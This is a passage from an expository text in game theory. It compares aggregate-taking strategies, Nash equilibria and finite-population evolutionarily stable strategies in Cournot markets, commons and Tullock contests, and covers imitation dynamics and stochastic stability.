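In the three-firm market, a firm that takes the total Q as given expects to earn 90 − Q on each unit, however many it makes. It wants to produce as much as it can if Q is below 90, and nothing if Q is above 90. The ATS is therefore 30 units each. The price then equals the unit cost of 10 and every firm earns zero profit, which is the outcome of perfect competition. The ATS is not strict, because a firm that takes Q as given expects zero profit from any output. It is not a Nash equilibrium either, because a firm that cut its output to 15 would raise the price to 25 and earn 225.

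### Aggregate-taking in the standard examples

In the commons with the kinked output curve, a user who takes total input as given wants to contribute more as long as average output exceeds 1, the cost of a unit of input. Average output falls to 1 when total input reaches 30, so three aggregate-taking users contribute 10 each and the surplus disappears. In a Nash equilibrium, users neglect the harm their input does to others. Alós-Ferrer and Ania point out that aggregate-takers also neglect the harm their input does to themselves, which makes the tragedy of the commons worse.

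The same reasoning gives a total of 72 tokens in the common-pool resource game, so Gordon's theory that users dissipate the whole rent is a theory of aggregate-taking. In the contest with r = 1, each unit of spending has an expected return of V/x, so total spending equals the prize.

| Game | Nash action | ATS | Total of all actions at the ATS | Payoff to each player at the ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
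| Cournot, three firms | 22.5 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Generalized Nash demand game, two players | 33⅓ | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Commons, three users | 6.67 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Common-pool resource, eight users | 8 | 9 | 72 | no more than the outside activity pays |
| Contest with r = 1, four players | 18.75 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Contest with r = 1/2, four players | 9.375 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

In every row but the last, a player's payoff at a fixed aggregate is linear in the player's own action. All actions give the same payoff at the ATS, so the ATS is not strict. When r is below 1, each further unit of spending adds less to the payoff, and rV/n is a strict ATS.

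An ATS does not always correspond to perfect competition. In the market for differentiated goods with β = θ = 1/2, three aggregate-taking firms produce 1.28 times their Nash output, but their price is still twice the unit cost. Each firm ignores its effect on the aggregate but still accounts for the fall in its own price as it sells more of its variety. *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2009) makes the same point about a different model of product differentiation.

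Two firms that set prices for complementary goods have no ATS without a cap on prices. In the earlier example, a firm always gains by raising its price when the aggregate is held fixed.

In public goods and teamwork games, taking the aggregate as given means doing as little as possible. A person who takes the height of a flood barrier as given sees only the cost of contributing to it, so the aggregate-taking strategy is to contribute nothing, even when each unit is worth more to the contributor than it costs.

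### Stability in a small population

Evolutionary stability comes from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a few individuals with a different strategy (mutants) cannot spread. In an infinite population, one mutant has no noticeable effect on everybody else, so it can get ahead only by raising its own payoff. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is then always a Nash equilibrium strategy.

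*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended evolutionary stability to finite populations. If all n players play the same game, the smallest possible invasion is by a single player, who can affect the others' payoffs. Let x₁ be the aggregate when one player, the mutant, chooses s and the other n − 1 choose s*. Then s* is a finite-population ESS if the mutant earns no more than the others do, and it is strict if the mutant earns less.

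The three concepts differ only in which payoffs they compare.

| Concept | What must hold for every other action s |
|---|---|
| Symmetric Nash equilibrium | π(s*, x*) ≥ π(s, x₁) |
| ATS | π(s*, x*) ≥ π(s, x*) |
| Finite-population ESS | π(s*, x₁) ≥ π(s, x₁) |

A Nash player compares payoffs before and after a deviation, but the ATS and ESS conditions each compare two actions at a single aggregate. Quasi-submodularity can therefore link these two conditions.

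Schaffer also described an ESS in terms of relative payoff, a player's own payoff minus that of the others. If everybody else plays an ESS, a player maximises relative payoff by playing it too, and the maximum is zero. An ESS is therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which players care about relative payoffs. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, connects this with an older "beat-the-average" game, in which each player's payoff is their lead over the average payoff of the others. These leads add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum even if the original game isn't.

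In the three-firm market, suppose a firm makes q units and its two rivals make t units each. Its lead over each rival is

(q − t)(90 − 2t − q),

which is largest at q = (90 − t)/2. This equals t only when t is 30. The relative-payoff game therefore has its symmetric equilibrium at the competitive output.

### Spite

In evolutionary theory, spite means lowering one's own payoff in a way that lowers the others' payoffs more. The usage goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1970.

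If one of the three firms raises its output from the Nash level of 22.5 to 30, total output rises to 75 and the price falls to 25. The firm's profit drops from 506.25 to 450, but each rival's profit drops further, to 337.5. The deviating firm now earns 112.5 more than each rival, so the Nash output is not an ESS.

Starting from 30 units each, no firm can gain a lead in this way. If one firm makes q units instead, it earns (30 − q)² less than each rival, as long as the price stays positive. A firm that cuts its output to 15 earns 225 instead of zero, but its rivals, still making 30, earn 450 each. Alós-Ferrer and Ania stress in the published version of their paper that a mutant loses in relative terms even if it chooses a best reply.

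Players can also act spitefully by doing less. In the three-person flood barrier game, where each unit costs 1 and is worth 1.5 to everyone, each person receives 3.5 if all contribute. If one stops, that person's payoff falls to 3 but the others' payoffs fall to 2, so contributing nothing is the ESS, although it is never a best reply. In the teamwork game, any common effort is a Nash equilibrium, but zero effort is the only ESS. If the payoff is twice the minimum effort minus one's own effort, three people who each put in 5 receive 5 each. If one stops working, that person receives 0 and the others receive −5 each.

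Whether spite raises or lowers actions depends on whether a larger aggregate hurts or helps players. Alós-Ferrer and Ania consider games with a strictly increasing aggregator in which a larger aggregate always hurts. If s* is globally stable, meaning that it does at least as well as any rival action however many players have switched, it cannot be below a symmetric Nash action ŝ. If it were, one player moving from ŝ to s* would lower the aggregate, so the players who stayed at ŝ would earn more than before. By global stability, the player who moved would earn at least as much as they do, and would therefore gain by moving, so ŝ would not be a Nash action. A similar argument shows that s* cannot exceed ŝ when a larger aggregate always helps.

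The Nash and ESS actions can coincide. Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, derive conditions for this that generalise two familiar cases: constant-sum games, where any gain for one player is a loss for the others, and games in which each player is too small to affect anyone else.

### Why an aggregate-taking strategy is stable

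An action s* is strictly globally stable if players who keep it earn strictly more than those who switch to any other action s, for any number of switchers from one to n − 1. In the three-firm market, if two firms cut their output from 30 to 15, the price rises to 40 and they earn 450 each, while the third firm, still producing 30, earns 900.

The general result is that if a symmetric aggregative game is strictly quasi-submodular and its aggregator is strictly increasing, any ATS is strictly globally stable and is the only ESS. The proof uses only the definitions.

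1. Let s* be an ATS and s any other action. Let x* be the aggregate when everybody plays s*, and let xₘ be the aggregate when m players have switched to s, where m is between 1 and n − 1.
2. Because s* is an ATS, it is at least as good as s when the aggregate is x*.
3. Suppose s is higher than s*. The aggregator is strictly increasing, so xₘ is larger than x*. The lower action, s*, is at least as good at x*, so strict quasi-submodularity makes it strictly better at the larger aggregate xₘ.
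4. Suppose instead that s is lower than s*. Then xₘ is smaller than x*. The higher action, s*, is at least as good at x*, so it is strictly better at the smaller aggregate xₘ.
5. All players face the same aggregate xₘ. Those who play s* therefore earn strictly more than those who play s. This holds for every m, so s* is strictly globally stable, and the case m = 1 makes it a strict ESS.
6. Suppose some other action t were also an ESS. Let n − 1 players choose t and one choose s*. By step 5, with t as the rival action and m = n − 1, the lone player earns strictly more than the others. But t can only be an ESS if a lone mutant never earns more than the others. So s* is the only ESS.

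It follows that the game has at most one ATS, since a second one would be a second ESS.

The mutants always move the aggregate in the direction that makes their own action less attractive. If they produce more than everyone else, the price falls, which hurts those who produce a lot. If they produce less, the price rises, which mostly benefits those who kept their output high. Aggregate-takers do well in relative terms because players are large enough to change the aggregate.

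### What strictness adds

Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove a version of this theorem with ordinary quasi-submodularity and an aggregator that need not be strictly increasing. Any ATS is then an ESS and is weakly globally stable, meaning that players who switch never earn more than those who stay. They assume a strict ATS to get the strict conclusions, including uniqueness.

That assumption fails in the three-firm market, as it does in any Cournot market with a constant unit cost. Alós-Ferrer and Ania call the competitive output a strict ATS whenever demand falls strictly, which is an oversight, but their conclusion about the market is correct. They also give a direct argument from Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1997 paper on imitation in Cournot markets. Let q* be the competitive output, q any other output, and Qₘ the total when m firms have switched to q. The profit advantage of q* over q changes between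 the totals nq* and Qₘ by

[P(Qₘ) − P(nq*)](q* − q),

because the two cost terms cancel. If q is below q*, the price at Qₘ is higher and both factors are positive. If q is above q*, both are negative. The advantage is at least zero at nq*, so it is strictly positive at Qₘ. Strict quasi-submodularity extends this argument to games with no prices or costs in them.

Schipper's assumptions, ordinary quasi-submodularity and a unique ATS, aren't quite enough for the conclusion that aggregate-takers do strictly better than everyone else. Suppose three players choose between 0 and 1. Action 0 always gives a payoff of 0, and action 1 gives 0 at totals of 0, 1 and 2 but −1 at a total of 3. The game is quasi-submodular and 0 is the only ATS. But all players earn 0 whenever they choose different actions, so both actions are ESS and neither ever does better than the other. Strict quasi-submodularity excludes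 this game because the two actions tie at more than one total.

The strict theorem also requires a strictly increasing aggregator. In the earlier example with the payoff −s·x, action 0 is an ATS, but it only ties with a single mutant when the aggregator is the minimum. The minimum does not cause this problem in the teamwork game, because zero effort is a strict ATS and Alós-Ferrer and Ania's version of the theorem applies.

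### Resisting one mutant and resisting many

By Leininger's theorem, mentioned earlier, an action that resists one mutant in a quasi-submodular aggregative game also resists any number of mutants who all play the same rival action. The proof starts from an ESS instead of an ATS and adds mutants one at a time.

Suppose s* does at least as well as s when m players have switched to s, and one more player switches. If s is higher than s*, the aggregate rises or stays the same, so the lower action, s*, remains at least as good. If s is lower than s*, the aggregate falls or stays the same, so the higher action, s*, remains at least as good. Since s* is an ESS, it does at least as well as s when m = 1, and therefore for every m up to n − 1.

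Leininger adds that if the game is strictly submodular, or strictly quasi-submodular, any ESS is strictly globally stable. This is slightly too strong, because the definition of an ESS allows a tie when there is one mutant. The induction step makes the inequality strict only for two or more mutants.

Consider three players who each choose 0 or 1, where the advantage of action 1 at total x is d(x) = 1 − x. This advantage falls as x rises, so the game is strictly submodular. Suppose everyone starts at 0.

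| Players who switch to 1 | Total x | d(x) | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | the player who stayed at 0 |

Action 0 is an ESS, but it only ties with a single mutant. Leininger's corollary, which starts from a strict ESS, avoids the problem.

According to Alós-Ferrer and Ania, Schaffer (1988) called an ESS globally stable if it does strictly better than the mutants whenever there are at least two of them; strictness isn't required against a single mutant. The theorem implies that every ESS of a strictly quasi-submodular game with a strictly increasing aggregator is globally stable in this sense. Such a game also has at most one ESS if there are at least three players, because step 6 of the earlier proof needs a strict inequality only for n − 1 mutants. With two players, there can be two ESS. For example, if the advantage of action 1 is again 1 − x, both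 actions are ESS because they earn equal payoffs whenever the players choose differently.

The three-player example has no ATS. If everybody plays 0, the total is 0 and action 1 is better by 1. If everybody plays 1, the total is 3 and action 0 is better by 2. Leininger's theorem therefore covers cases that the theorem about ATS does not.

### Contests that cost more than the prize

Rent-seeking contests provide an economically important case of an ESS without an ATS. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, show that a contest can have an ESS in which the players together spend more than the prize is worth. Economists call this overdissipation. The ESS is

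s* = rV/n

for every r up to n/(n − 1), the same limit as for the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Total spending is rV, whatever the number of players, so it exceeds the prize when r is above 1.

An ATS exists only if r is at most 1. Leininger, like Alós-Ferrer and Ania, leaves out the case r = 1, where V/n is an ATS but not a strict one. If r is above 1, the payoff s^r·V/x − s is convex in s and its stationary point is a minimum, so an aggregate-taking player would want to spend either nothing or as much as possible.

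Suppose four players compete for a prize of 100 and r is 1.2. In the ESS each spends 30, for a total of 120. Each wins with probability 1/4 and expects to lose 5. If the aggregate were held fixed, a player would do better by spending nothing, so 30 is not an ATS. But if one player stops spending, the aggregate falls by a quarter. The other three then win with probability 1/3 and expect 33.3 − 30 = 3.3 each. The player who quit improves from −5 to 0 but ends up behind the others, who improve from −5 to 3.3.

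The limit on r comes from comparing the payoff of a player who quits, which is 0, with the payoffs of those who remain. Each of them expects V/(n − 1) − rV/n, which is at least zero when r is at most n/(n − 1). The payoffs tie when r equals this limit. With four players and r = 4/3, each spends 33.3, and if one quits, all four earn 0. The ESS of this contest therefore resists one mutant only weakly, as in the example with d(x) = 1 − x.

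The same can happen in a market. Suppose again that each of the three Cournot firms must pay a set-up cost of 600 if it produces anything. No ATS exists, because a firm would want to expand without limit at any total below 90 and would rather close at a total of 90. But 30 units each is still an ESS, even though every firm loses 600. A firm that closes earns zero, but the price then rises to 40 and the other two earn 300 each.

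Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that overdissipation relies on implausible behaviour, because players accept expected losses that they could avoid. This objection has force if the ESS represents the behaviour of firms that can track their own profits, but less if it represents the outcome of selection based only on relative payoffs.

Leininger's 2019 paper offers another reading. In many political contests the losers pay for the winner's prize, for example through taxes or tariffs. Suppose they share the cost equally. The winner gains V and each loser pays V/(n − 1), so the difference between winning and losing is nV/(n − 1). Substituting this for the prize in the Nash formula gives

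(n − 1)/n² · r · nV/(n − 1) = rV/n,

which is the ESS of the original contest. With four players, a prize of 100 and r = 1.2, the players spend 120, but the amount at stake for each is 133.3. By this measure they never overspend, since r cannot exceed n/(n − 1). This makes the behaviour easier to understand, though in a contest for an outside prize the players still spend more than they can win.

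ESS spending is always n/(n − 1) times Nash spending. It is twice as high with two players, a third higher with four, and 1 per cent higher with a hundred. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) prove in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* that the same ratio holds if each of n potential players takes part only with some fixed probability. If players also decide whether to pay an entry fee, they enter at least as often in the ESS as in the Nash equilibrium. Total expected spending, including fees, can then exceed the prize even when r is below 1.

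### The converse in supermodular games

The implication is reversed in quasi-supermodular games, where a larger aggregate makes higher actions more attractive. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that every ESS is then an ATS. Let s* be an ESS, and suppose one player switches to a lower action s. The aggregate falls or stays the same, and s* is at least as good as s at this new aggregate. Since s* is the higher action, it is also at least as good as s at the original aggregate x*. Now suppose the player switches to a higher action. If that action were strictly better than s* at x*, it would still be strictly better after the aggregate had risen, and s* would not be an ESS.

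But an ATS of such a game need not be an ESS. In Diamond's search model with α = 1 and a cost of s²/2, a person who searches with effort s receives sx − s²/2. If nobody searches, x is 0. With x fixed at 0, any positive effort gives a negative payoff, so zero effort is an ATS. If one person searches, however, x equals that person's effort, so the searcher receives s² − s²/2 = s²/2 while the others receive nothing. With three people, this game has no other ATS and therefore no ESS.

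Resistance to mutants also works differently. Leininger shows that in supermodular games, an action that resists m + 1 mutants also resists m. The reverse can fail. In the earlier search game with efforts of 0 and 1, an effort of 0 resists one mutant but not two, because a single searcher does worse than the others, while two searchers do better than the third person.

Games that are both submodular and supermodular, such as the teamwork and public goods examples, satisfy both theorems. Their ESS and ATS are the same.

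### Comparing derivatives

Possajennikov (2003) discovered the link between taking the aggregate as given and evolutionary stability in *Evolutionary foundations of aggregate-taking behavior*, before the order-based theorems were proved. The paper assumes smooth payoffs and compares first-order conditions.

Suppose everyone else plays s*, and let X(s) be the aggregate when one player chooses s. That player's relative payoff is π(s, X(s)) − π(s*, X(s)), and its derivative in s is

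∂π/∂s(s, X) + [∂π/∂x(s, X) − ∂π/∂x(s*, X)]·X′(s).

At s = s* the bracket is zero because a change in the aggregate affects both players equally. The condition then reduces to ∂π/∂s = 0, which is also the first-order condition for an ATS.

The second-order conditions differ. At s*, the second derivative of relative payoff is

∂²π/∂s² + 2·∂²π/∂s∂x·X′,

whereas an aggregate-taker's has only the first term. In a submodular game the extra term is negative or zero, so relative payoff can peak at s* even if the payoff at a fixed aggregate does not. In a supermodular game the extra term makes a peak harder to achieve. For the search model, the expression is −C″ + 2α. An interior solution of the first-order condition is therefore sure to be an ESS if C″ is always above 2α, as Alós-Ferrer and Ania also find.

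As they summarise Possajennikov's conditions, an ATS is an ESS if relative payoff has a single peak in the mutant's action, and an ESS is an ATS if the payoff at a fixed aggregate has a single peak in the player's own action. A negative second derivative at s* is not enough. In the contest, the second derivative is negative for all r below n/(n − 2). With four players that bound is 2, but a mutant who spends nothing does better than the others once r exceeds 4/3.

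*Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games* (Possajennikov, 2012) applies the same cancellation to players' beliefs. Suppose each Cournot firm believes that the total will rise by k units for each extra unit it makes. It chooses q so that 90 − Q = kq, and three such firms make 90/(3 + k) units each. A belief of k = 1 gives the Nash output of 22.5, k = 3 gives the joint optimum of 15, and k = 0 gives the ATS of 30. Possajennikov shows that if relative payoff decides which beliefs survive in a finite population, only k = 0 can be stable. This belief is false, since the total does respond, but firms that hold it earn more than firms that don't. If players instead meet at random in an infinite population, only beliefs that match the total's actual response at equilibrium can be stable.

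### Missing strategies and unequal players

The theorem about ATS applies only to games that have one. Alós-Ferrer and Ania note that an ATS exists if the actions form a closed and bounded interval, and payoffs are continuous and have a single peak in a player's own action at each aggregate. Weaker conditions suffice in quasi-supermodular games, because the best action at a given aggregate rises with the aggregate and Tarski's theorem applies. In quasi-submodular games the best action falls as the aggregate rises, and it can jump past the point where it would have matched the action everyone takes, so an ATS may not exist.

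Restricting the available actions can also remove the ATS. If the three Cournot firms can produce only multiples of 20, no common output gives a total of 90, so there is no ATS. There is no ESS either. If all three produce 20, a firm that switches to 40 earns 400 while the others earn 200. If all three produce 40, a firm that switches to 20 loses 200 while the others lose 400. Rock-paper-scissors, coded as before so that it is strictly quasi-submodular, also has neither, since every action loses to another.

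The symmetry assumption is harder to drop than the existence assumption. Comparing two players' payoffs shows which action is better only if both players have the same payoff function. Suppose one of the three firms has a unit cost of 2 and makes 20 units, while the others have a unit cost of 10 and make 30 and 35. The total is 85 and the price is 15. The low-cost firm earns 260 and the others earn 150 and 175, so the firm with the smallest output earns the most. But at this price, each firm would earn more from 35 units than from 20.

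## Imitation of the most successful player

The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy does not specify how players come to adopt one. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, described a process by which firms in a Cournot market do so. The firms need not know the demand curve or their own profit function. They see what every firm produced and earned in the last round, and they copy the quantity of the firm that earned most. In the long run they produce the competitive (Walrasian) quantity rather than the Nash quantity.

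The model has four parts:

- Firms choose from a finite grid of outputs that includes the competitive one.
- In each round, each firm has a fixed chance of revising its output and otherwise repeats it. This is the model's inertia.
- A firm that revises copies an output that earned the highest profit in the previous round, and picks at random if several did.
- With a small probability ε, a firm ignores this rule and picks any output on the grid at random. Such a mistake can also represent a deliberate experiment.

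### One mistake in the three-firm market

Suppose the three firms choose from a grid with steps of 2.5 and all start at the Nash output of 22.5. One firm then picks 30 by mistake.

| Event | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 32.5 | 506.25 each |
| The first firm makes a mistake | 30, 22.5, 22.5 | 25 | 450, 337.5, 337.5 |
| The second firm copies the first | 30, 30, 22.5 | 17.5 | 225, 225, 168.75 |
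| The third firm copies them | 30, 30, 30 | 10 | 0 each |

The mistake costs the first firm 56.25, but it now earns more than its rivals, so they copy it. The second firm's profit falls from 337.5 to 225 when it copies the first. Firms that compare themselves only with each other in the latest round cannot notice that their profits have fallen.

A mistake in the other direction does not spread. If one or two firms go from 30 back to 22.5, they earn less than the firms still producing 30, so they return to 30 when they next revise.

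However, two simultaneous mistakes to different outputs can move the firms away from the competitive output. If one firm picks 22.5 and another picks 40, total output is 92.5 and the price is below cost. The firm with the smallest output then loses least, so all three may end up at 22.5. It therefore takes two mistakes to leave the competitive output but only one to reach it.

### Stochastic stability

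The general argument counts mistakes in the same way.

1. Call a list of everybody's current outputs a state. The chances of moving to each possible next state depend only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain.
2. Without mistakes, a state in which all firms produce the same amount never changes, because there is nothing else to copy. Such a state is absorbing. No mixed state can last forever, since there is always some chance that all firms revise at once and copy the same leader.
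3. With mistakes, the process can get from any state to any other. The share of rounds that it spends in each state then settles down to a long-run value that does not depend on where the firms started.
4. As ε approaches zero, these shares approach limits. A state is stochastically stable if its limit is positive.

Every uniform state on the grid is absorbing, so absorption alone cannot select an outcome. Some of these states are much easier to leave than others, however, so rare mistakes can select among them.

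A version with only two outputs, the Nash output of 22.5 and 30, allows an exact calculation. All three firms revise in every round, and each makes a mistake with probability 0.1, in which case it picks either output with equal chance. When all firms produce 22.5, it takes 7 rounds on average until one picks 30. The others then copy it, and a return to Nash requires all three to pick 22.5 by mistake in the same round, which takes 8,000 rounds on average. If the probability of a mistake is 0.02, these average waits become 34 rounds and a million rounds.

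On the full grid, the contrast is smaller because two mistakes are enough to leave the competitive output. In a given round, the chance that firms leave it is of order ε², and the chance that they begin to return is of order ε. The share of time they spend away from it is therefore of order ε, which goes to zero as mistakes become rare.

### From markets to aggregative games

Schipper extended the theorem from Cournot markets to quasi-submodular aggregative games with finitely many actions. The proof uses Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson's concept of a recurrent set, a minimal collection of absorbing states that the process cannot leave through a single mistake. At least one recurrent set always exists, and every stochastically stable state belongs to one. The state in which everyone plays the aggregate-taking strategy forms the only recurrent set if a single mistake can move the process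 there from any other uniform state but cannot move it away.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania reach the same conclusion with two numbers that Glenn Ellison introduced in 2000. The radius of a state is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the process away from it for good. Its coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach it from the state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is the only stochastically stable one.

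The proof needs only two cases for a strictly globally stable action, meaning one whose players earn more than any number of players who have switched to the same rival action. When everybody plays the stable action, a lone deviator earns less than the others and nobody copies the deviator, so the radius is at least 2. When everybody plays something else, a lone player who switches to the stable action earns more than the others, who may then copy it, so the coradius is 1.

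This argument works in any finite symmetric game, whether or not it is aggregative. If a strictly quasi-submodular game with a strictly increasing aggregator has an aggregate-taking strategy, that strategy is strictly globally stable and is therefore the only action that imitators use in the long run. For example, three imitators on the kinked commons contribute 10 each and lose the whole surplus, and imitating neighbours stop contributing to the flood barrier.

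The result also covers some games without an ATS. In the four-player contest with r = 1.2 and a prize of 100, spending 30 is strictly globally stable. If the players share the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, so that payoffs are not random, imitators end up spending 30 each, for a total of 120, which is more than the prize is worth.

Imitators also reach the stable state quickly. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ania, the expected wait is of order 1/ε whatever the number of players, so halving the mistake rate ε roughly doubles the wait. In many coordination games, a fixed share of the population has to make a mistake at the same time, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of players. The wait for imitators also depends on the constant multiplying 1/ε. This constant is larger on a finer grid, for instance, because a random mistake is less likely to land exactly on the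 competitive output.

### What a tie can do

The theorem can fail if quasi-submodularity is not strict. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, the aggregate is the sum of their choices, and the advantage of action 1 over action 0 at totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 is d = (1, 1, 0, 0). If everybody plays 0, the total is 0 and action 1 is better, so 0 is not an ATS. If everybody plays 1, the total is 3 and the two actions tie, so 1 is the only ATS.

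If one player switches from 0 to 1 at all-0, the total rises to 1 and that player earns more than the others, who then copy the switch. If one player switches from 1 to 0 at all-1, the total falls to 2, where both actions earn the same. Imitators then choose between the actions at random, and all three may choose 0. One mistake is thus enough to leave either state, and both are stochastically stable. If all players revise in every round and break ties with equal probability, the share of time spent at all-0 approaches one sixth as mistakes become rare.

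Schipper's 2004 manuscript assumes ordinary quasi-submodularity and that an aggregate-taking outcome exists "uniquely". If this means unique among profiles in which all players choose the same action, the example contradicts the theorem.

One could also allow players to choose different actions in an aggregate-taking outcome. The profile (1, 1, 0) is then a second such outcome, because at a total of 2 nobody strictly prefers the other action, and the theorem no longer applies to the example. But then it doesn't apply to the three-firm market either, because any three outputs that add up to 90 form an aggregate-taking outcome. Strict quasi-submodularity rules out the example while still covering the market.

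A single tie can change which outcomes are stochastically stable, even in a strictly submodular game. In the four-player contest with r = 4/3, the ESS is for each player to spend 33.3. If one player stops spending, all four earn zero, so everybody may copy that player. Once nobody spends anything, a player who spends any amount below 100 by mistake wins the whole prize, and the others copy that amount. Every common level of spending below 100 is therefore stochastically stable, whereas at any r slightly below 4/3 only the ESS is.

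### Firms that remember

Imitators in Vega-Redondo's model remember only the last round. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) accepts that this suits biology, where each generation replaces the one before, but doubts that it suits firms trying to learn. A firm cannot recognise an error without comparing its profit with what it earned before.

Suppose the firms remember at least one earlier round and copy the output with the highest profit they can recall. When one firm moves from 22.5 to 30, its profit of 450 is the highest in that round, but every firm remembers earning 506.25 at 22.5. The firm therefore goes back to 22.5, and a single mistake no longer dislodges the Nash equilibrium. To do that, the mistake would have to earn the firm more than its rivals earn in the same round and more than any firm remembers earning before.

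Between 22.5 and 30, no single mistake both raises a firm's profit and puts it ahead of its rivals. A firm that produces more may get ahead of its rivals, but it earns less than before. A firm that produces less may earn more than before, but its rivals gain even more.

Pairs of mistakes can still move the market:

- From 22.5 each, suppose one firm goes to 20 and another to 25. The total and the price stay the same, and the firm making 25 earns 562.5, the highest profit anyone remembers. All firms move to 25, and similar pairs of mistakes take them up to 30.
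- From 30 each, suppose one firm goes to 0 and another to 45. The price is then 25 and the firm making 45 earns 675. When all firms copy it, the price falls to zero and each loses 450.
- After the firms have forgotten the 675, a single firm that drops to 22.5 loses only 225. The others copy it, and the market is back at the Nash equilibrium.

Every grid output from 22.5 to 30 takes two mistakes to leave, and every other output takes one. All outputs in that range are stochastically stable. Alós-Ferrer proves the same result for any number of firms, if demand is concave, marginal cost rises with output and the grid is fine enough. The result requires firms to remember only one round, and longer memory doesn't change it. The range shrinks as the number of firms grows, because the Nash and competitive outputs move closer together.

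Alós-Ferrer and Ania generalised this result in 2009. They assume that a larger aggregate hurts everyone, and that payoffs are quasi-submodular both in the aggregate and in the total of the others' actions. Long-run actions then lie between a strict symmetric Nash action and a strict ESS. The ATS is always among them if payoffs have a single peak in a player's own action, and if the aggregate does not rise when one player moves a step up and another a step down. The whole range is stable only under somewhat stronger conditions. Contests with r below 1 are quasi-submodular in the aggregate but not in the others' total, because a contestant's best reply at first rises with that total.

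Inertia, which makes no difference in the original model, matters a great deal here. Suppose one firm mistakenly raises its output from 22.5 to 30, and then no firm revises until all of them have forgotten the Nash profits. The firms then remember only a profit of 450 from producing 30 and 337.5 from producing 22.5, so they copy the output of 30. The chance of such a pause does not shrink with ε, so one mistake is again enough to leave the Nash equilibrium.

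Alós-Ferrer leaves out inertia for this reason. The 2009 paper, however, gives each player only some chance of revising each round. Taken literally, this assumption makes the ATS the only stochastically stable action again, even with memory. The objection therefore applies to firms that reconsider their output every round, and much less to firms that sometimes leave it unchanged for longer than they can remember.

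### Unequal costs

Copying the highest earner makes sense if all firms have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, give one firm slightly lower fixed costs than the rest, in a market with linear demand and constant unit costs. Its rivals mistake this advantage for the effect of its output. However small the cost difference, if the output grid is fine enough, every state in which all firms produce the same output is stochastically stable. The journal version, *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (2010), describes the Walrasian result as fragile to the slightest asymmetry in costs.

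In the three-firm market, suppose one firm's fixed costs are 1 lower per round, a saving of about 0.2% of its Nash profit, and the grid has steps of 0.01. All firms start at 30. If the favoured firm slips to 29.99, it earns about 1.30 including its saving, while the others earn 0.30, so they copy it. A series of such slips can take the market down to the joint optimum of 15, or even to zero, and another series can take it far above 30.

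The result depends on whether the cost difference or the grid step is made small first. With steps of 2.5, the favoured firm's smallest possible move away from 30 leaves its profit 6.25 below its rivals', before counting its cost saving. If the saving is below 6.25, the competitive output is still the only stochastically stable one. So for a given grid, a small enough cost difference does not change the stable output.

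A stochastically stable state may also be very rare. The theorem gives low outputs a positive share of the time, but in this market, with a saving of 1 and steps of 0.01, the share is tiny. Suppose all three firms produce 25. A lower output spreads only if the favoured firm picks it and it is at least 24.94. Nearly any higher output up to 40 can spread, whichever firm picks it. If mistakes are equally likely to lead to any grid point, the market is more than 700 times as likely to move up from 25 as to move down.

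Larger cost differences can matter in practice. Apesteguia and colleagues simulated three firms over 60 rounds, giving one of them a bonus of about 6 per cent of its Nash profit. Excluding the bonus, average profits were 38 per cent higher than in simulations without a bonus when firms made mistakes a tenth of the time, and 35 per cent higher when they made mistakes a fifth of the time. In a laboratory test in the same paper, the competitive output was the most common choice with or without such a bonus, although average output was only about midway between the Nash and competitive levels.

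### Firms that change their rule

All these models assume that firms always imitate. Ding and colleagues let firms choose between imitating and playing a best reply to the last round. A firm that reconsiders its rule can adopt only a rule that some firm already uses, and it can always adopt the rule of the firm with the highest average profit since that firm last revised its rule. Firms can make mistakes in choosing both rules and outputs.

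Suppose three firms have imitated each other for nine rounds, each producing 30 and earning nothing. One of them switches to best replies by mistake and cuts its output to 15. It earns 225 and the other two earn 450 each, so best replies look worse in a direct comparison. But the imitators' average profit over all ten rounds is 45, while the switching firm's average under its new rule is 225. The imitators may therefore adopt best replies too, and the market then moves to the Nash equilibrium.

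The return from the Nash equilibrium also begins with a single mistake. If one firm becomes an imitator, it still produces 22.5 and earns the same as the others. Because both rules earn the same profit, all firms may become imitators. One mistaken output of 30 then starts the same rise in output as before.

When mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about outputs, exactly two outcomes are stochastically stable. In one, all firms play best replies at the Nash output, and in the other, all firms imitate at the competitive output. When both kinds of mistake are equally common, many more outcomes are stochastically stable. In a four-firm example from Ding and colleagues, where the Nash output is 15 and the competitive output is 18, imitators can settle on any whole-number output from 0 to 60.

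Ding and colleagues partly extend the first of these findings to strictly quasi-submodular aggregative games. They show that when mistakes are equally common, the Nash and aggregate-taking outcomes are among the stable ones. They assume that there is an ATS and a single pure Nash equilibrium, and they infer from quasi-submodularity that best-reply play converges to that equilibrium. This does not follow, because quasi-submodularity concerns the total of all actions, while best replies depend on the total of the other players' actions. A counterexample adds two actions to the coded rock-paper-scissors game. The fourth action is the best reply to itself but never to rock, paper or scissors, and the fifth is the ATS. The game can remain strictly quasi-submodular with a single pure equilibrium, yet players who start with rock, paper or scissors and always choose best replies never reach it.

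## Optimisers against imitators and other committed players

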